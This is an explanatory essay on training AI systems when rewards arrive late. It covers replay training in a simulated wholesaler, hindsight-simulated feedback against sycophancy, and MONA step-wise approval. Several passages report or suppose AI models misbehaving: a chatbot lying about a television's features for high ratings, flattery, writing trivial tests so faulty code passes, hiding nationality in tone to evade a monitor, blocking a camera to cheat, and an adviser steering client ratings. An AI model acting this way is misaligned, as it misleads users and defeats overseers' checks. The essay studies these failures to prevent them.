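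Ding and colleagues change the parameters directly when a click that was counted as a failure leads to a late purchase. Their method estimates what the parameters would have been with the right label and sets them to those values. On one set of advertising data, this gave about 85% of the improvement in ranking that full retraining would have brought. The correction took 15 seconds, while training the original model took more than 22 minutes. The networks were small, however, and learned from a fixed list of clicks. In reinforcement learning, a wrong reward also influences which actions the model tries next, and correcting one label would not supply data on the actions it never tried.

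The three methods handle changed preferences, slow judges and late purchases. None was tested on a case where a developer discovers years later that a language model's apparently good work was faulty.

### When the model's actions affect the outcome

Forecasts are easy to reward when the forecaster cannot influence the event, because a developer can score thousands of different forecasts against a single outcome and can use events from years ago. Records of old roofs are less helpful because they show how well those roofs lasted as built, but not how well they would have lasted with different flashing. Anyone who wants to test a new method has to build a roof and wait.

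An agent that runs a business takes many actions before anyone can judge the result. This creates the further problem of credit assignment, which means working out which actions caused the result. If a shop loses money over a quarter, the cause may be one bad order in the second week or a small mistake repeated every day. A simple method gives every action in the quarter the same reward. Over enough quarters the useful actions will stand out, because they occur more often in good quarters than in bad ones, but this may take far more quarters than the developer can run.

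Another approach is to train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how promising the situation is after each action. A drop in the estimate suggests that the action was bad. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) reports that an improved critic raised agents' success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points across five sets of tasks. But the critic must learn from the final results too, so it is least reliable for actions taken long before the outcome.

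Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) studied the problem in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, using a simulated business called SMB Bench. A language model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning it starts a new conversation with only its own notebook and the company's records, and it can make up to 60 queries and other calls before the day begins. It is scored only on how much the value of the business has changed by the end.

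Several consequences of the model's decisions appear late or not at all. When the shelves are empty, the sales records omit the customers who left without buying. In some versions of the game, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries order less in the following weeks. The model can complete these deliveries by having the missing goods bought locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price, but this uses up cash it needs for later orders.

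Sixteen models played 18 versions of the game three times each, which produced 859 valid runs. For comparison, the researchers wrote a fixed rule that orders according to recent sales and current prices. It earned an average of $6,412, and only three models earned more. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon each made about $7,700, and Claude Fable 5.2 made about $7,300. The worst model lost $8,667. A more elaborate script based on wholesalers' advice earned $10,795.

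Many models failed to act on their own notes. Bansal and colleagues examined nine of them in detail. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. In 323 quarters with customers who reacted to poor deliveries, models connected falling orders to their own shortfalls 69 times, but they protected all the restaurants within three days in only 12 of those cases. These counts understate the ability of some models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had protected most of its restaurant orders by day 14 and had little left to change.

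### Replaying from a saved morning

A simulator, unlike a real business, can return to an earlier morning and try a different decision. Bansal and colleagues took cases where two models had written that they should buy more but had not done so. They restored those mornings, placed the orders described in the notes, and let the simulation continue. The value earned over the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. Because everything before the order was the same, this method isolates the effect of the missed purchase much better than comparing two separate quarters.

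They then used replay for training. They had first tried to avoid the long wait by scoring each morning's onion order separately by its estimated profit. The scores rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell because large onion orders filled the storage rooms and used up money needed for other products. Training on an early measure of success can make a model worse at the real task, much as rating roofers on the day they finish could lead them to sweep up well and neglect the flashing.

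In the replay method, the researchers restored a morning between days 60 and 85 from an earlier run by a leading model. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, then played the rest of the quarter four times, with the same history and the same future chance events. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. In one example, the original run lost $3,632. Two of the new attempts lost $2,725 and $2,883, and the other two lost just over $3,700. Training made the actions in the first two more likely and those in the other two less likely.

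Replay reduces the credit-assignment problem but does not solve it. The procedure still gave equal credit to every action over the remaining 5 to 30 mornings. It also learned nothing from half of the 16 starting points, where all four attempts succeeded or all four failed.

A reward of 0 or 1 proved safer than profit in dollars. With dollar rewards, an attempt that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000, which lowered the average so much that the three surviving attempts looked excellent even when they did worse than the original run. From the same starting points, the share of attempts that finished fell to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% with rewards of 0 or 1. The two methods also scaled rewards differently, so the size of the penalty may not be the only reason. Still, a penalty larger than any defendant could pay can also do harm in training by hiding the differences between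 ordinary attempts.

Bansal and colleagues tested the trained model on a business they had kept out of training and compared it with the untrained version under the same instructions. Each played 12 quarters.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times per quarter it withdrew customers' protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

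The trained model kept its commitments to customers more consistently, but both versions lost money. The $1,489 difference between their results is 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Better instructions seem to have helped far more than training. On another business, which the researchers used for development, new instructions took the untrained model from a loss of $8,599 to a profit of $1,216, partly because fewer runs ended early. Training raised the profit to $2,419.

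On the test business, the trained model protected its customers by spending $11,868 a quarter on emergency local purchases, nearly three times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Most of that money went on goods that suppliers had earlier offered on credit. The model kept less than a day's stock, although deliveries took longer than that to arrive. Every replay in its training started on day 60 or later, so no reward depended on how it stocked the business in the first two months. Bansal and colleagues suggest starting future replays between days 12 and 59.

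## Judging a model with hindsight, and the risk that it steers the judgment

SMB Bench takes the wholesaler's profit from the company's records, regardless of what the model writes in its notebook. Advice is harder to score, because developers often rely on a rating from the person who received it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. People usually judge an answer right after reading it, before they have acted on it.

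### Why immediate ratings reward optimism

Suppose a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets to buy. The chatbot falsely tells him that the cheapest has 8K, and he is delighted and rates it five out of five. He won't discover the error until he gets home. His rating depends on how he expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has shaped that expectation. It can raise its rating by finding him a better television or by making him more hopeful about a bad one, and the second is often easier. Optimistic answers earn higher ratings, so training makes them more common even if the chatbot has no plan to deceive anyone.

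The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an extreme case of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who felt like both a god and a prophet, "That's incredibly powerful."

Milder versions appear in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

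The early and late effects of a model's manner can also differ. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt better during conversations with an AI that sought a relationship with them than with one that avoided it, by about 2.5 percentage points. The benefit faded over repeated sessions, and their long-term well-being did not improve.

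### Advice, decision, simulated outcome, rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed training on hindsight feedback, a rating that someone gives after seeing an outcome. Exposing people to the real consequences of bad advice would be expensive and ethically doubtful, so their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, generates the consequences. In their main experiments, a large language model played the customer and a smaller one played the shop's chatbot:

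1. The chatbot, which can see each product's features and price, answers the customer's questions.
2. The customer buys one of three products or leaves without buying.
3. A simulator reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.
4. The customer, who has dealt with two shops, decides which gave better service.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice that won.

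With immediate feedback, the customer makes the comparison without step 3.

Liang and colleagues also scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. An unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. The table shows their results for one chatbot, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

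| Training | Satisfaction | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, the chatbot's own smaller model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that customers liked, although they would have done better to buy nothing. Training with hindsight also made a related chatbot more truthful on tasks other than shopping. Its average score on four tests of whether it made up facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after ordinary training.

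Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and gave each of them one of 10 shopping scenarios. Half dealt with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on hindsight. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

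| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who had only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

The differences in the later results are too large to attribute to chance among the participants, but the study was artificial. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, nobody spent any money, and the "later" results came only a few moments later, in a session that took about five minutes. The experiment shows that people revise their ratings when they learn that a chatbot misled them, but not how they would rate advice after living with the result for a year.

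Hindsight also failed in one of the published examples. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. He bought it, and it met his requirement. Since the simulator showed him only the facts about the product he bought, he had no reason to complain about the extra $180. This resembles overtreatment. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals the facts about all three products, which would expose the omission.

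### Why the simulator must not read the advice

The chatbot's words should affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the customer buys. If the simulator were also given the conversation, it might treat the false claim about 8K as true and generate an outcome in which the television worked as promised. The customer would then give a high rating in hindsight too, and training would reward the lie. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions.

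With that separation, random mistakes by the simulator do limited harm. Suppose honest advice always leads to a suitable television and a lie always leads to an unsuitable one. If the simulator is wrong 20% of the time, regardless of what the chatbot said, honest advice gets a good report 80% of the time and a lie gets one 20% of the time. The gap shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60, but honesty is still rewarded more. False blame weakened the roofer's incentive in the same way.

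Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the simulator always wrongly credits one brand with 8K, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand. The chatbot cannot cause the simulator's errors, and Liang and colleagues are right that it gains nothing by distorting the simulator, but it can still gain by exploiting errors that are already there.

Good average accuracy is therefore not enough. A simulator could be right about 99 brands and wrong about one, and training could send every customer to that one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead proposes choosing the simulator whose worst error is smallest. Let *V*(π) be the real value of a way of behaving, π, and *V̂*(π) its value in the simulator. The aim is to find

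**the simulator that minimises the largest value of |*V*(π) − *V̂*(π)| over every π the model might learn.**

Someone still has to collect real outcomes to find out where the simulator is wrong.

### A year in which to influence the rating

A developer could avoid simulator errors by waiting for the real outcome. Suppose a bank trains a financial adviser model on the ratings clients give one year after its first recommendation, and the model answers their questions during that year. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits every earlier step with the final rating, so any message that tends to raise the rating becomes more common, whether or not it helps the client.

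The model might learn to warn clients in January that the year will be terrible, so that a mediocre one pleases them. In November it might mention their gains and leave out the fees. Executives who release good news in the months when their shares vest respond to a similar incentive. A simulated year gives the model less opportunity to steer the judgment, provided that it sends no messages during that year.

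People act on what models tell them. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

Longer contact may also change the people who give the rating. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title states its main finding, includes a three-week experiment with 1,400 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed questionable personal decisions with it in 12 sessions. A client who finds other people tiring may be less likely to seek the second opinion that would expose bad advice.

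Hindsight helps only if the client eventually recognises the mistake. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and frequently regretted it immediately. A later rating would reflect that regret. In about 50 other cases, users came to believe elaborate falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, such as that others were conspiring against them. Some lost money or ended relationships, but most still held the belief when the conversation ended and might have rated the advice highly even a year later.

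Many clients will not answer a survey after a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and only 37% completed the second survey, on average about a year later. The researchers adjusted their estimates for those who dropped out, and nobody in that study was trying to influence who replied.

The model advising the bank's clients would have a reason to influence who answers the survey. Suppose 600 of its 1,000 clients are satisfied and would rate it 4, while 400 are dissatisfied and would rate it 2. The true average is 3.2. If half of the satisfied clients reply but only a fifth of the dissatisfied ones do, the average of the replies is about 3.6. If the model then encourages unhappy clients to close their accounts, and half of the dissatisfied clients who would have replied leave before the survey, the average rises to almost 3.8, even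 though nobody has received better advice. The bank could prevent this by using account records for everyone who started, much as a hospital can count every patient who arrives with a disease.

### Approving each step without waiting

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach to hindsight and keep later results out of the reward. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, asks an overseer to judge how useful each step is likely to be in future. The two kinds of training reward a step as follows:

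**Ordinary training: immediate reward + all later rewards.**

**MONA: immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of the step's future value.**

Training with MONA doesn't reward an adviser's actions in January for their effect on December's rating. The adviser can still plan ahead, but training rewards a plan only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, a model under this objective has no incentive to control later events or rewards. It still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the current step.

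The method targets reward hacks that need several steps. In a reward hack, a model earns a high reward in a way its developer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method in three settings.

In the programming test, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded tests for being correct but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, so that bad code could pass. The model earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. Trained with MONA on the same rewards, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote much better code. The researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

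In the loan test, a model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, and the monitor did not detect this. For example, the model described a Welsh woman's finances favourably but wrote that an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA performed about as well as a model can without using nationality.

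The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it through tone.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes, but with MONA it pushed in only one.

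In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the data that Google DeepMind had released from a neural-network version of this test. The agent cheated in 91.5% of attempts after ordinary training and in none with MONA. These figures confirm the published result, though Heath did not repeat the full training. Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with small models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. An agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that an imperfect overseer is safe.

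### Which measure to distrust

Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight simulation addresses sycophancy, which needs only one flattering reply, and that MONA cannot. But they think including outcomes in the reward encourages longer schemes, and they would rather reduce flattery by helping overseers judge each reply.

They support this with another version of the loan test, in which they trained only the model that rewrote the application and a fixed copy made the decision. The approval for each summary depended on the score of the resulting decision. The trained model soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because this led the fixed copy to higher-scoring decisions.

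The customer in hindsight simulation is in a similar position to the fixed copy, since the chatbot's words influence his choice and the result determines the reward. In the television example, this influence is useful because the chatbot scores well by steering him to a set with the 8K he wanted. In the loan test, though, the score itself rewarded discrimination. Hindsight simulation therefore makes more sense when the outcome measure is reliable and the rater's forecast is not, while MONA makes more sense when the overseer's judgment is more reliable than the outcome measure.

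### The overseer as a standard of care

MONA's overseer judges the decision rather than its result, as a court does when it applies a standard of care. Unlike a court, she decides whether to approve without seeing the result, so hindsight cannot bias her. She also judges every step in training, while a court sees only the few cases in which a patient sues.

The weaknesses are similar too. A doctor may order a useless scan because it looks careful, and a model may learn to add useless warnings if its overseer likes them. An overseer can also share her profession's mistakes. If most advisers recommend funds with high fees, she may approve of those funds too.

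The overseer need not limit the model to steps she would have thought of herself. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers should usually approve a step if they can see why it helps. In theory, if the approval for each step equals what an expert could go on to achieve from there, the model will do at least as well as the expert. But it will not learn strategies that no overseer can recognise as good. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant.

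A better forecaster could widen the range of strategies an overseer approves, but this is also risky. If the overseer of the loan model asks a prediction market how well each summary will score, traders may notice the nationality hidden in one and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve that summary without knowing why it would score well.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, since developers can usually still detect reward hacking and correct it. They intend it for models whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. A model trained with MONA may still stumble on a harmful plan, or pursue one for reasons unrelated to the reward.

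### Two funds and one adviser

Suppose the bank's model can recommend either of two funds. The steady fund gains 4% every year. The risky fund gains 8% in most years, but each year has a 10% chance of a crash that halves its value. The risky fund's average return is 0.9 × 8% − 0.1 × 50% = 2.2%, so most clients should prefer the steady one. The table shows the chance that the risky fund is ahead, under the true 10% crash risk and under the 2% risk assumed in a simulator.

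| | True risk of 10% | Mistaken risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 90% | 98% |
| After ten years | 35% | 82% |

If the bank trains the model on real ratings collected after a year, the model may learn to favor the wrong fund even if it never manipulates anyone. Suppose clients give a 5 for a gain of 8%, a 4 for a gain of 4% and a 1 for a crash. The risky fund earns an average rating of 4.6 and the steady fund a 4, because the ratings understate how much worse a crash is than a modest gain. Heath mentions the same danger in trading systems that earn small, steady profits while exposing their owners to a rare disaster.

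Rewarding the model with the client's actual return would solve the problem of the scale, but a crash hits every client at once, so ten years of results from a million clients contain only ten independent chances of a crash. There is a 35% chance that no crash occurs in those ten years.

A simulator can show the client ten years of simulated results in a minute. At the true crash risk, the steady fund comes out ahead 65% of the time, and the model should learn to recommend it. But if the simulator uses an annual crash risk below about 6.7%, the risky fund will come out ahead more often than not, and training will favour recommending it.

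With MONA, a human overseer could look at how the risky fund makes its money. If she sees that it sells insurance against market crashes, she can reject the recommendation on the first day. She would also have no reason to approve a misleading letter in November, and the model would gain nothing from the letter's effect on the client's rating in December. But if she too thinks the risk is 2%, she will approve the fund, and later losses will not change the model's reward unless somebody changes her mind.

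Her caution can also cost clients money. Suppose another fund safely earns 8% a year by a method she cannot understand. If she rejects it, a client who puts 100,000 in the steady fund will have about 148,000 after ten years instead of 216,000.

The bank could combine the two methods by giving the overseer a simulation of the fund alone, based on its holdings and the amount invested. That would give her some of the benefit of hindsight before she approves or rejects the recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues warn against simulations in which the model, or someone it can influence, keeps acting. This one would leave out later messages from the model and decisions by the client, so the model's words could not change the result. The model could still learn to recommend funds whose risks the simulator understates, so the overseer would have to check the simulator's assumptions as well as the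 advice.
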